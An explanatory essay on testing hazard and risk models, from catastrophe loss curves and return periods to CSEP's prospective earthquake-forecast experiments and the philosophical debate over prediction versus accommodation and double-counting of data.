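# Testing hazard and risk models on events that happened after they were built

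## What hazard and risk models predict and how they are fitted to the past

A hazard model estimates how often a dangerous event of a given strength occurs at a place or in a system, such as a river topping its levee or the ground under a city shaking hard enough to crack walls. A risk model combines the hazard with what lies in its path and how easily those things break, and gives probabilities of loss. Insurers use such models to set premiums, engineers use them to write building codes, and banks use related models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. Builders nearly always fit these models to past events, and someone then has to evaluate them.

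Suppose a team finishes a flood model in 2022, and a great flood comes down the river in 2024. The team could test the unchanged model by looking up the probability it gave to a flood of that size, or they could add the flood to the record and fit the model again. Hydrologists routinely do the second. According to *Floods*, a primer from the US Geological Survey, the estimated size of a "100-year flood" changes as records grow, especially after a huge flood. Both uses are sensible, but once the model has been fitted to the 2024 flood, its agreement with that flood is very weak evidence that it predicts well. How weak depends on what the model contains and where its numbers come from.

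### From simulated events to a loss curve

The most elaborate risk models are the catastrophe models that insurers use for hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and wildfires. The *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a draft guide from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, divides these models into hazard, vulnerability, exposure and financial modules, though each vendor uses its own terms.

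Historical records are too short to contain the worst events that could happen, so modellers first build a catalogue of simulated storms or earthquakes, each with a path, a strength and a yearly probability. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of a loss-simulation engine, describes 10,000 simulated years as a common length. These are better thought of as 10,000 versions of a single year under present conditions than as a reconstruction of the last ten millennia.

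The last step on the hazard side gives each event a footprint, a map of its local intensity, such as the peak gust or water depth at every point on a grid. The exposure data list the buildings, with their locations, construction and insured values. A vulnerability curve links intensity to the mean damage ratio, the average share of a building's value destroyed at that intensity. Two neighbouring houses can suffer very different damage in the same wind, so the model also includes a spread around that mean. Finally, the financial module applies the deductibles and limits in the insurance policies.

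For example, a simulated flood might put a metre of water in a house worth $400,000. If the curve gives a damage ratio of 25% at that depth, the damage is $100,000, and with a $10,000 deductible the insurer pays $90,000. If that flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, it adds $900 to the insurer's average annual loss. The full model repeats this calculation for every event and every policy.

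The two most important outputs are the average annual loss and a curve that gives, for each size of loss, the yearly chance of a loss at least that large. The average annual loss is the sum of the losses in all the simulated years divided by the number of years. Modellers draw the curve by ranking the 10,000 yearly losses from largest to smallest. Losses at least as large as the hundredth on the list occur in 100 of the 10,000 years, so their yearly chance is 1%. Understanding Uncertainty's *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes* explains that the largest loss has a yearly chance of 0.01%. The far end of the curve therefore depends on one simulated year. Modellers draw one version of the curve for the worst single event in a year and another for the year's total, and anyone who checks a curve against real losses has to know which version it is.

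Insurers took up these models after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. According to the NAIC, catastrophe modellers projected after landfall that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Insurers who relied on their own past claims did not believe it. The final figure was $15.5 billion, and several insurers failed. The projection was an early but narrow success on an event the modellers had not used to build their models. Because they made it after the storm had hit, it tested their estimate of the damage from a given hurricane but not of how often such hurricanes occur.

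An average of historical losses may also overstate future losses after a large hurricane. NAIC cites a similar finding by the actuarial firm Milliman that wildfire losses from before 2017 probably made insurance rates too low, while losses from the extreme seasons that followed may have made them too high.

### Exceedances and return periods

An exceedance is an outcome worse than a given level, and the model states the probability of exceeding that level. The return period of an event is the average time between events of at least that size, or one divided by their yearly probability. A 100-year flood therefore has a 1% chance of happening each year, and two such floods can come in consecutive years.

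Earthquake engineers usually work with a longer window. A typical hazard map shows, for each place, the strength of shaking that has a 10% chance of exceedance in 50 years. USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?* sets out how to turn such a statement into a yearly rate. Let r be the average number of exceedances per year, so that 50 years bring 50r of them on average. If they arrive independently of one another, the Poisson law (the standard formula for counts of independent events) puts the chance of having none at e^(−50r). A 10% chance of at least one is a 90% chance of none, so:

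- e^(−50r) = 0.90
- 50r = −ln 0.90 = 0.10536
- r = 0.002107 per year
- return period = 1/r = 474.6 years

Engineers round this to 475 years. USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* gives the same exact value, along with a rule of thumb that yields 476. Dividing 50 by 0.10 gives 500 years, which is too long because it ignores the 50-year periods in which the shaking exceeds the level more than once.

The same formula shows that the term "100-year flood" should offer little reassurance. The expected number of such floods over 50 years is 0.5, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

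The assumption that events are independent fails for earthquakes, because large ones set off aftershocks. USGS therefore removes aftershocks from the catalogue before it estimates rates. The resulting rate describes main shocks only, so comparing it with a count of all later earthquakes would wrongly suggest that the model's rate is too low.

### Forty years of floods

Modelers estimate r in the formula through calibration, also called fitting, which means setting a model's parameters so that its outputs match recorded events. Validation means checking whether the model is accurate enough for its intended use. Modelers often have to use the same evidence for both.

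A hypothetical river gauge has records for the 40 years from 1982 to 2021, during which the river topped a certain levee twice, in 1987 and 2007. The simplest model has one parameter, the yearly chance of such a flood. The obvious estimate is 2/40, or 5%, which makes it a 20-year flood. Forty years is a respectable length of record for this kind of estimate, since USGS asks for at least ten years of data and puts more trust in thirty.

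The team stops work on the model in 2022. This is the model's freeze date, after which nobody changes it. The floods of 1987 and 2007 and the 38 dry years are in-sample, because the team used them to build the model. The flood of 2024 is out-of-sample.

At 5% a year, the team's model implies 40 × 0.05 = 2 floods in 40 years, which exactly matches the record. This match is nearly worthless as a test of the model, because the team got the 5% by dividing those two floods by those 40 years. If there had been five floods, the team would have estimated 12.5% a year, and the model would have matched the record just as well.

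The true rate could be far from the fitted rate. If the true chance of a flood were 2% a year, about 19% of 40-year records would contain two or more floods. If it were 10%, about 22% would contain two or fewer. So this record can't reliably distinguish a 50-year flood from a 10-year one, and the perfect fit doesn't reveal that uncertainty.

Adding adjustable parts to a model can improve its fit to the record while making its predictions worse. Both floods in the record came in years ending in 7, so a second team gives those years a rate of their own. There are four of them (1987, 1997, 2007 and 2017), two with floods, so their rate is 50%, and every other year gets zero. The second model fits the record far better. It gives the exact sequence of years with and without floods a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, which is roughly 175 times the plain model's 0.05² × 0.95³⁸, or about 0.036%. But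 it gave zero probability to a flood in 2024, and one occurred that year, after the model was built.

This is called overfitting. The model is fitted to chance features of its record as well as to the lasting pattern, so it matches the old data better and new data worse. Overfitting is obvious in the model with the sevens, but it is harder to spot when a team tries thirty climate indices and keeps the one that best matches two floods, because the resulting model looks plausible.

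In-sample agreement is still some evidence for a model. A model that fails to reproduce the record it was fitted to has something wrong with it. Catastrophe models also take much of their content from physics and engineering rather than from the loss record, so a good fit counts somewhat in favor of a model with few adjustable parts, because it could have fitted badly. Each adjustment made after looking at the fit weakens that evidence.

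Outsiders often can't tell how many adjustments were made. *External catastrophe Model validation* (2012), published by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, illustrates how an insurer might check a model bought from a vendor. It does not assess the product, but it draws on real material about a US hurricane model from the vendor RMS. RMS built some of its vulnerability curves from claims data and others from engineering judgement. It then compared modelled with actual losses for many portfolios and storms, "iterating if necessary". If RMS changed a curve because of this comparison, the comparison became part of the fitting and its storms are in-sample, even though the step appears under the heading of validation.

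The same document shows that long-run averages are also hard to check against the historical record. In figures that RMS filed with Florida's commission on hurricane loss models, its model gave an average annual loss of $3.47 billion for wind damage to homes in the state, 30% more than the $2.67 billion calculated from historical storms only. Three rival vendors' models were 22% to 28% above their own historical figures. RMS says that 110 years are too few to include the full range of possible hurricanes. This is statistically sound, because when rare, very large losses make up much of the average, most century-long records will fall short of it. But a vendor whose model was 30% too high could give the same explanation. Agreement among the four vendors is also weak evidence that their models are right, because all of them worked from largely the same hurricane history. Oasis LMF acknowledges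 that observations exist only for the shorter return periods, and that users rely on expert judgement for the rest.

### Two meanings of "backtest"

Broadly, a backtest is any comparison of a model's outputs with recorded events, whether the events happened before or after the freeze date. People in different fields use the word for quite different exercises.

In banking, the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, defines backtesting as comparing a bank's daily profits and losses with its value-at-risk, a model's estimate of the worst loss to expect over a given period at a given level of confidence. For a bank-wide model, the Committee sets the confidence level at 99% and the comparison period at the prior 12 months. A day on which the loss exceeds the estimate counts as an exception. With about 250 trading days in a year, an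 accurate model should produce two or three exceptions. Each estimate comes before the result that tests it, so backtesting is a continuing check on a model already in use. Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, likewise treats out-of-sample validation as part of development and backtesting as a check that continues after deployment.

US supervisors give banks more latitude. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is not binding, lists back-testing as one of several ways to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes. If the errors repeatedly exceed the bank's own threshold, the guidance suggests adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. Data from a bad month can therefore be used first to test one version of a model and then to calibrate the next.

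Outside banking, a backtest often applies a model to events that have already happened. The Lloyd's document describes how RMS forecast hurricane activity for the following five years by blending several models. RMS weighted the models by "back testing", which measured how well each could "forecast" the activity of the previous 50 years. Because these scores set the weights, those 50 years are in-sample for the blended forecast. A bank's good backtest shows that its estimates held up on days nobody had yet seen. A good score for the blend over those 50 years would be much weaker evidence, even though it could also be called a good backtest.

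The split probably arises largely from differences in how much data is available. A trading desk produces a new result every working day, and even within banking, Open Risk Manual limits reliable backtesting to market risk, some retail credit and the more frequent operational incidents. The river in the example produces one peak flow a year and tops its levee perhaps twice in forty years. A flood modeller who accepted only the banks' kind of backtest could wait decades for enough data to score a model.

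## Events before and after a model is finished

Because new events take so long to occur, most modellers test on events already in the record. The value of such a test depends on what the builders could have known about those events while they were still making choices about the model. Even if they didn't use data from those events to fit the model, they may remember the outcomes well.

### Four kinds of test

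A hindcast is a model's output for a period that was already over when the team built the model. The flood team's perfect match with its own 40-year record was a hindcast, and the team had that record while it built the model. Hindcasts are still useful for finding serious mistakes. Werner, Zechar and colleagues compared a set of Italian forecasts with past earthquakes in this way in *Retrospective evaluation of the five-year and ten-year CSEP-Italy earthquake forecasts*.

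In a test on held-out data, the team fits the model to part of the record and checks it against the rest. The held-out part can be a random set of years or a separate region, and it need not come later than the data used for fitting. The held-out events don't affect the fitted parameters, but they may strongly influence the team's choice of what to hold out. The river topped its levee in 1987 and 2007. If the team fits the model to the first 20 years and holds out the last 20, it gets a rate of 5% a year, expects one flood in the second half and finds one. If it fits the model to the even years and holds out the odd ones, it gets a rate of zero, which rules out the two floods in the held-out years. Both splits look natural, so a team that knows the dates can pick the one that favors its model without feeling that it cheated.

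Earthquakes cluster, which creates a further problem. If a main shock is in the fitting data and its aftershocks are in the held-out data, the model gets credit for identifying a location it was fitted to.

Held-out data also become less useful for testing each time the team changes the model in response to the score, because the held-out events become a little more like fitting data. If a team tries 20 worthless versions of a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that stops at the first pass and reports only that version will report a good result for a worthless model.

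A pseudo-prospective test gives the model only data from before the test period, although the model's builders could already know what happened. Holding out the years of the river record after 2001 meets this definition, but splitting the record into odd and even years doesn't. Modellers often repeat the test over consecutive windows, forecasting each one from the data before it. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) calls this approach widely adopted and treats it as preparation for a prospective test or a complement to one.

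Keeping the data in time order stops a modeller from using a later event to forecast an earlier one, but it doesn't restrict the choice of method, region or size threshold. A hydrologist who remembers that the 2007 flood followed a wet autumn will probably think of using autumn rain as an input, even if the software receives no data from after 2001. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) warn in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* that modellers can build known features of the test data into a model "consciously or unconsciously".

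A prospective test uses events after the freeze date, with the forecast and the scoring rule fixed in advance. Nobody can fit a model to an earthquake that hasn't happened, so this prevents the most important leak, but smaller ones remain. If the flood team decides to score its 2022 model only because a flood arrived in 2024, the flood has influenced the decision to test, even though the forecast was frozen. A team whose river hadn't flooded might never have tested its model. Someone can also extend a test until the result changes, or publish only the successes. Even if 20 worthless forecasts are registered in advance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. If all 20 are on a public list, though, readers can see how many were tried.

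### How CSEP runs a prospective test

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) is an international network of centres that test earthquake forecasts. It grew out of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment in California, which required every team to submit its forecast before 1 January 2006. By 2018, according to Schorlemmer and colleagues, CSEP had four centres and was testing more than 400 models and model versions.

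A typical long-term forecast is a table of how many earthquakes the modeller expects in each map cell and magnitude range over the test period. The California region has 7,682 cells, each a tenth of a degree on a side. Because the forecast gives separate numbers for each cell, nobody can argue afterwards that an earthquake 40 kilometres away was "near" the predicted place.

Modellers and testers agree beforehand on the region, the cells, the magnitude threshold, the period and the scoring methods. They also agree on one authoritative catalogue, because agencies can assign different magnitudes to the same earthquake. The usual threshold in California is magnitude 4.95, and two of the 40 earthquakes in the test described below have a listed magnitude of 4.97. A modeller who could choose the catalogue afterwards might be able to exclude them by picking one that lists them below the threshold.

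Models that forecast the next day or the next three months need fresh data for each forecast, so their builders give the source code to the testing centre, which runs it without them. The modeller has what CSEP calls "zero degrees of freedom" once the test begins.

Over the years, CSEP has added new scoring tests and applied them to old experiments. Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues (2018) defend this in *Prospective CSEP evaluation of 1-day, 3-month, and 5-year earthquake forecasts for Italy*, arguing that the forecasts remain independent of the data because the models were already lodged. This is true of the forecasts, but whoever picks a new test may know which models will do well on it. They also concede that a modeller might have built a different forecast for a different score.

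They also judged the Italian forecasts at a significance level of 0.01 instead of CSEP's original 0.05. Their reason is sound, because the tests assume that earthquakes occur independently and so reject forecasts too readily when earthquakes cluster. But the change also makes it easier for a model to pass. They reported it after the five years were over, so strictly the verdicts are retrospective, even though the forecasts were prospective.

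### Sixteen hybrids in California

The best forecast in the original California experiment (2006 to 2010) was HKJ, by Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson. It turns the locations of past earthquakes, including small ones down to magnitude 2, into a smooth map of expected earthquake rates. In *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models II*, Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2014) tried to improve HKJ by combining it with competing forecasts.

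Rhoades and colleagues multiplied the HKJ rate in each cell by a factor that rose with the rate in a partner model. Two parameters set the shape of that factor and a third set the overall total. They fitted all three to the earthquakes of 2006 to 2010, of which there were 31 in the whole state and at most 22 in the southern part that many of the partner models covered. Those five years had been a prospective test for HKJ and its rivals, but they were in-sample for the hybrid models.

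They measured success by information gain per earthquake, a logarithmic score on which a gain of 0.25 means that a hybrid made the observed record about 28% more probable per earthquake than HKJ did. To account for overfitting, they subtracted a penalty for the fitted parameters. The best two-model hybrid, which used GPS measurements of how fast the crust is straining, had a raw gain of 0.74 and kept 0.57 after the penalty. Five of the 14 two-model hybrids were significantly better than HKJ, far more than the one in 20 they would have expected by chance. Even so, they called retrospective testing "a poor substitute for prospective testing", and they submitted all 14 to CSEP, along with two three-model hybrids.

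Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, scored the 16 hybrids and six of the original forecasts on the 40 earthquakes from 2011 to 2020. None of the forecasts was significantly more informative than HKJ, and the most promising hybrids did badly.

| Partner model combined with HKJ | What the partner uses | Gain over HKJ, 2006–2010 (fitted) | Gain over HKJ, 2011–2020 |
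|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Plate motions, GPS and faults | about +0.25 | −0.42 |
| PI | Places where earthquake activity fluctuates strongly | about +0.25 | −0.71 |
| SHEN (southern California) | Crustal strain from GPS | more than +0.5 | −0.68 |

A gain of −0.71 means that the record was only about half as probable per earthquake under the hybrid as under HKJ alone. The southern result is based on only 13 earthquakes, so its exact size is unreliable, but the drop from above 0.5 to −0.68 is large enough to take seriously.

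For the whole state, the fitted scores ranked the two-model hybrids in roughly the reverse order of their performance in the later decade. Rhoades and colleagues had found two of the hybrids to be significantly worse than HKJ after the penalty, and those two scored about the same as HKJ in the later decade. Their maps already looked much like the HKJ map, so their scores had little room to fall relative to HKJ's.

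Bayona and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the small number of earthquakes used in the fit. They also mention a decline in the partner models' own performance and a lack of large earthquakes on the major known faults. Such earthquakes might have improved the scores of partner models that use faults and crustal movement. Multiplication makes these problems worse because a low rate in the partner model pushes the hybrid's rate below that of HKJ, and several earthquakes then struck where rates were low. A penalty based on the number of fitted parameters cannot correct for these problems.

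Results from GEAR1, a global hybrid model, support the small-sample explanation. GEAR1 was calibrated on 1,085 earthquakes and continued to outperform both of its component models on 651 later ones. However, it also uses a different formula, so sample size may not be the whole explanation.

### How prospective was it?

Bayona and colleagues call the whole decade prospective, but 11 of the 40 earthquakes had happened by the time *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models II* appeared online on 30 September 2014. Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues had already reported on the hybrids in September 2013, after eight of the earthquakes, in *Multiplicative Hybrids of Models from the Five-Year RELM Experiment*. The fitting used no data from after 2010. On a strict reading, the test was pseudo-prospective for between eight and 11 earthquakes and prospective for at least 29.

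The distinction hardly affects the conclusion here, because any knowledge of the early earthquakes used in building the hybrids would most likely have improved their scores, and they still scored worse. If they had scored better over the same decade, the 11 early earthquakes would cast doubt on the result, and a sceptic would want to see the last 29 scored alone.

Bayona and colleagues also introduced new scoring methods in the same paper that reported the results. The comparison with HKJ doesn't depend on them, because it used a test from 2011, and the new version of that test gave nearly the same result. Rhoades and colleagues raised a better objection before the results were in. They noted that the original forecasts were designed for 2006 to 2010 and that an ideal test would have used updated versions. But HKJ was just as old, and it still outperformed the hybrids that had looked best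 when the models were fitted.

### Ten years in Italy, and newer results

The Italian experiment was more encouraging. Modellers submitted 19 five-year forecasts before 1 January 2010, and 14 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more occurred over the next five years. Taroni and colleagues found that the best forecasts took account of faults and historical earthquakes. Forecasts that used only the shorter record from modern instruments and local variations in the ratio of small to large earthquakes did poorly.

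Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues (2024) extended the evaluation to ten years in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*. The best forecasts again used fault information, along with catalogues going back more than a century, and the rankings were stable over time. The researchers suggest that ten years of Italian earthquakes may be enough to separate good forecasts from poor ones. Because the ten years include the first five, some agreement with the earlier result was inevitable. No model adequately described how the earthquakes clustered in space, a failure that comparing the models only with each other would have missed.

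CSEP's more recent work concerns next-day forecasts in California, where the data come in much faster. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, a preprint, covers 27 models that CSEP ran automatically from August 2007 to August 2018. It compares their more than 50,000 forecasts with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. As the title indicates, some of the models were consistent with what happened. Bayona and his co-authors report that system failures destroyed some of the forecasts, especially after 2016. Rerunning the code could replace them, but the replacements would be pseudo-prospective forecasts.

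*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) makes the surviving forecasts public as a benchmark for new models. In *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts*, Serafini, Werner and colleagues (2025) report that UCERF3-ETAS, a newer model that combines California's faults with aftershock statistics, beat every model in the database in most periods.

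This evaluation is described as "retrospective". The older models had to forecast earthquakes that had not yet happened, but the main papers on UCERF3, the newer model, came out between 2014 and 2017, when much of the test decade was already over. UCERF3 may well be better, but the models were not tested under the same conditions. The same will be true of every model built using this database, and more so as modellers learn which days the old forecasts missed.

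### A forecast map remade from old data

Pattern informatics is a method that marks as hot spots the places where earthquake activity has changed unusually compared with the regional background. Its developers published a hot-spot map of southern California for 2000 to 2009. After eight earthquakes above magnitude 5 had struck the area, Holliday, Rundle and colleagues remade the map with an improved procedure in *Systematic Procedural and Sensitivity Analysis of the Pattern Informatics Method*. The new map used only data from before 2000, and the first seven of the eight earthquakes lay on a hot spot or within 11 kilometres of one. The researchers wrote that the map "could have in principle predicted these events".

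The calculation used no later earthquakes, so this is a fair pseudo-prospective test by the definition above, but there are problems with the choices made around the calculation.

Holliday and colleagues compared 64 variants of the procedure, giving each two scores based on earthquakes from 1984 to 1994. Two variants beat the original on both scores. The researchers preferred the one with the lower gains, for theoretical reasons, and acknowledged "a subjective element" in choosing between the maps. The scores used no earthquakes from after 1999, but the researchers knew where recent earthquakes had struck when they made this choice.

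The change to the earthquake catalogue is more serious. The data behind the original map didn't include earthquakes from the area around San Simeon, where a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck in December 2003. Holliday and colleagues added a northern catalogue that did. Filling the gap was sensible and might have happened anyway, but the 2003 earthquake was a strong reason to look there.

They then tried different ways of merging the two catalogues over the whole region. With equal weights, the map missed San Simeon but showed some activity near Anza, the site of another of the earthquakes. With more weight on the northern data, activity appeared at San Simeon and vanished at Anza. They concluded that it was best to process the catalogues separately and join them at the end, "at least for this time period and these catalogs". They were now using the earthquakes of the test period to help choose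 the method, so the map's agreement with those earthquakes can't also count as a successful forecast.

The method was tested prospectively, since its developers submitted a version (the PI model in the table above) to the California experiment before 2006. On its own, it came fairly close to HKJ in the first five years, with a gain of −0.31. From 2011 to 2020 its gain was −3.38, meaning it made the record about a thirtieth as probable per earthquake as HKJ did. This version differed from the remade map and was running well past its intended period, so the result doesn't prove the remade map wrong. It does suggest that seven hits out of eight was a poor guide to how the method would perform on earthquakes its developers hadn't seen.

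### Texas sharpshooting

A hazard map redrawn after an earthquake it missed is a simpler case, because the earthquake is added directly to the map's data. *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2011) compares this practice to Texas sharpshooting, in which a man fires at a barn and then paints targets around the bullet holes.

In their North African example, a global hazard map from 1999 has a bull's-eye of high hazard at El Asnam in Algeria, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck in 1980. The map looks excellent as a hindcast. The largest earthquakes in the region after it came out were a magnitude 6.8 in Algeria in 2003 and a magnitude 6.4 in Morocco in 2004, and neither struck in the bull's-eye or in any other area of high hazard. Only these two earthquakes can test the map, because it was made after the 1980 one, but two are far too few to refute a map that gives the level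 of shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years.

The makers of Japan's national earthquake hazard map had discounted the possibility of a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, so the map needed revising after one struck in March 2011. But the new map should not get credit for matching that earthquake, because only earthquakes that happen after its publication can test it. Stein, Geller and Liu warn that it can take hundreds of years to learn whether a new map is better than the one it replaced.

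Critics of hazard maps can make the same mistake in the other direction. Stein, Geller and Liu begin their case with Tohoku, the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, all of which struck places mapped as relatively low hazard. These failures are well known because they were surprises. If a map is accurate, shaking should exceed its 10% level at about a tenth of all sites over 50 years, so anyone who collects only the exceedances can make a good map look bad. Stein, Geller and Liu propose a test that avoids this bias by comparing the whole map, as published, with all the shaking that followed, and checking whether it does better than a map that spreads the hazard evenly.

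## Why later events might count for more than earlier ones

CSEP's modellers submit their forecasts before the earthquakes happen, and Stein, Geller and Liu give a redrawn hazard map no credit for matching the earthquake that prompted it. Both rules assume that a match with a later event is better evidence for a model than a match with an earlier one. This assumption is less obvious than it seems, because a model's equations and numbers give a flood the same probability whether it happened before or after the model was built.

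Philosophers of science call it accommodation when someone builds a theory to fit an observation, and prediction when a theory fits an observation its builders did not use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts how William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed in the 1840s about whether prediction counts for more. Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. Mill thought such successes were well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientists cared about them. John Maynard Keynes took Mill's side in 1921 and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

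For hazard models, the case for later events runs as follows:

1. Builders can adjust a model until it fits the events they know about.
2. A fit obtained in this way is likely even if the model is wrong.
3. Builders can't adjust a finished model to events that haven't happened yet.
4. So success on later events is stronger evidence for the model.

### How far builders can adjust a model

Some theories can be made to fit any evidence. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, gives the example of a creationist who explains fossils by claiming that God put skeleton-shaped objects in the rocks when he made the world in 4004 BC. The creationist can explain any new find the same way.

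Hazard models are usually less flexible. The flood team could set its single rate to match any number of floods, but not any pattern of them. Suppose the river had topped its levee in eight consecutive years and never again. A rate of 20% would match the total, but if eight floods fall at random in 40 years, the chance that all eight are consecutive is about one in 2.3 million, whatever the rate. The real record could have been evidence against the model in this way but wasn't, which counts slightly in the model's favor.

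Climate modellers have argued over how much they adjust their models to match past records. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, disputes an article's claim that nearly every climate model "has been calibrated precisely" to twentieth-century records. In one large collection of models, simulated warming from 1900 to 1999 ranged from 0.25°C to 1.17°C. The range would have been much narrower if all the modellers had tuned precisely to the same observed warming. They could still have done some tuning, but the range shows that being able to adjust a model doesn't guarantee a close fit.

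### Would a wrong model have fitted too?

The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a model can't support it, because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Mayo (2014) uses the term "no double-counting" for the resulting rule that data used to construct a hypothesis should not also be used as evidence for it. She thinks the rule is too broad. Mayo (2008) explains that the reason to prohibit double-counting is that tests should be severe, and a test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had it been false.

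Giere's argument depends on an ambiguity in what it means for a hypothesis to be certain to fit the data. It may be certain to fit whatever the data turn out to be, or certain to fit whether or not it is true, and the fit is worthless as evidence only in the second case. Mayo gives the example of a teacher who averages her students' scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, and concludes that the class average is 1121. The teacher built this hypothesis from the scores and would have found one that fit whatever they were. But the hypothesis couldn't have fit the scores if it were false, and no new test could improve on the evidence she has.

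The flood record is a severe test of the claim that the yearly chance of a flood is below 20%, even though the team has already used the record to set the rate at 5%. If the chance were 20% or more, at most 0.8% of 40-year records would contain two floods or fewer, assuming that floods arrive independently and at a constant rate. The record can't single out 5% as the correct rate.

With more complicated models, there is a serious possibility that a wrong model will fit well. The California hybrids that fitted best, for example, did badly in the following decade. Science of Doom's *Opinions and Perspectives 6* (2019), a post on a climate blog, quotes a paper on tests of the climate model CM3 with different values for the size that cloud droplets must reach before they form rain. The value that agreed best with other evidence produced a "very unrealistic" history of twentieth-century temperatures.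 The paper suggests that this may be due to compensating errors, meaning that some other part of the model is wrong and a wrong droplet size cancels it out. If so, a modeller who chose the droplet size by its fit to past temperatures would make the model less realistic while making its record look better.

The same paper, as quoted in Science of Doom's *Models, On* (2017), describes a similar trade-off across climate models. The more sensitive a model is to greenhouse gases, the weaker the overall push from human influences must be for the model to reproduce the twentieth century. The push may be weaker, for example, because the model has more cooling from aerosols, the fine particles that industry puts into the air. Models with different sensitivities can therefore match past temperatures but predict different future ones, especially if the air gets cleaner.

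### Used data and old data

Builders can't fit a model to floods that happen after they finish it, or to earlier floods they don't know about. Suppose an archivist finds a levee keeper's logbooks for 1900 to 1939, which nobody on the flood team had seen. If the river has behaved the same way throughout, those records can test the 2022 model as well as records from the 40 years after 2022 could, and the team can run that test immediately.

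Worrall regards the order in which theory and evidence arrive as "a complete historical irrelevance". He asks whether the builders needed the evidence to construct the version of the theory that fits it. Evidence they didn't need is use-novel, even if everyone knew about it. His best-known case is the orbit of Mercury, which shifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory doesn't account for. Astronomers knew about the shift long before Einstein published general relativity, but Einstein didn't use it to construct the theory, so Worrall counts it as strong support.

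Worrall accepts that data used to set a value in a theory can still be evidence for that value. Someone who already accepts that light is a wave can measure the pattern that sodium light makes after passing through two slits and calculate its wavelength. The measurement is excellent evidence for that wavelength, but it gives no support to the wave theory, which would have yielded some wavelength whatever the measurement. Likewise, the number of floods in the record supports a rate of 5% for someone who already accepts that the rate is constant. Only the timing of the floods, which the team didn't need to set the rate, can give a doubter reason to accept that it is constant.

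It can be hard to establish whether modellers used a piece of data. In a blog post, the climate modeller Isaac Held (2016) considers modellers who never compare their model with the twentieth-century temperature record, but adjust it to other observations that are correlated, across many models, with sensitivity to greenhouse gases. Sensitivity affects how much warming the model produces for the past century, so the adjustment may also change the model's fit to that record. Held leaves open whether this is tuning. Later events avoid the question because nobody could have used them, even indirectly. Worrall's account doesn't remove this practical advantage.

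### Using one record twice

Many climate scientists accept a ban on double-counting, which means using the same data both to tune a model and to confirm it. Randall and Wood (2007) write that agreement with a quantity used in tuning "cannot be used to build confidence in that model". In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) reply that the ban doesn't follow from the Bayesian theory of evidence, in which data support one model over another if they were more probable under the first.

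A model with adjustable parameters gives the data a different probability at each setting. The Bayesian method averages these probabilities, weighting each setting by how plausible it was before anyone saw the data:

Pr(data | model) = sum over all settings of Pr(data | setting) × Pr(setting | model)

The modeller calibrates a model by comparing the terms in the sum to see which settings fit best, and assesses confirmation by comparing the models' totals to see which model the data favor. Both comparisons come from the same calculation, so the modeller counts the data only once. A model can have a higher total because its settings fit better on average, or because the settings that fit well were more plausible to begin with.

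The model with a separate rate for years ending in 7, which at its best setting beat the plain model by a factor of about 175, shows how this guards against overfitting. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the averages are:

- one constant rate: 1 in 31,980
- a separate rate for years ending in 7: 1 in 1,110
- a separate rate for one final digit, which could be any of the ten: about 1 in 10,200

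Averaging over the pairs of rates cuts the advantage from 175 to about 29, because most pairs fit badly. But the second team chose the digit 7 after seeing the floods. Including all ten digits in the average reduces the advantage to about 3, without holding back any data. A hydrologist's doubt that rivers respond to the last digit of the year easily outweighs an advantage that small.

Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in climate science. Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) compared models that included only human influences on the climate with models that also included natural ones. They fitted both kinds to past temperatures by varying the cooling effect of aerosols and the sensitivity to greenhouse gases. The best-fitting models all included natural influences, and their fits halved the plausible range for aerosol cooling. A strict ban on double-counting would have forced Harvey and Kaufmann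 to discard one of these results or split the temperature record.

The method requires an honest account of what was plausible beforehand. Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who finds an earring and some hair at the scene, names a rich guest as the likeliest killer, and then grows more confident because the earring and hair fit her, even though those clues were already counted. A modeller makes the same mistake by calling a model plausible because of the record and then testing it on that record. Steele and Werndl suggest working out how plausible the model would have seemed without the data, but they admit that it is unclear how to do this. It was easy in the flood example because there are only ten digits. But if a team tried 30 climate indices and reported one, only the team knows that the other 29 belong in the average.

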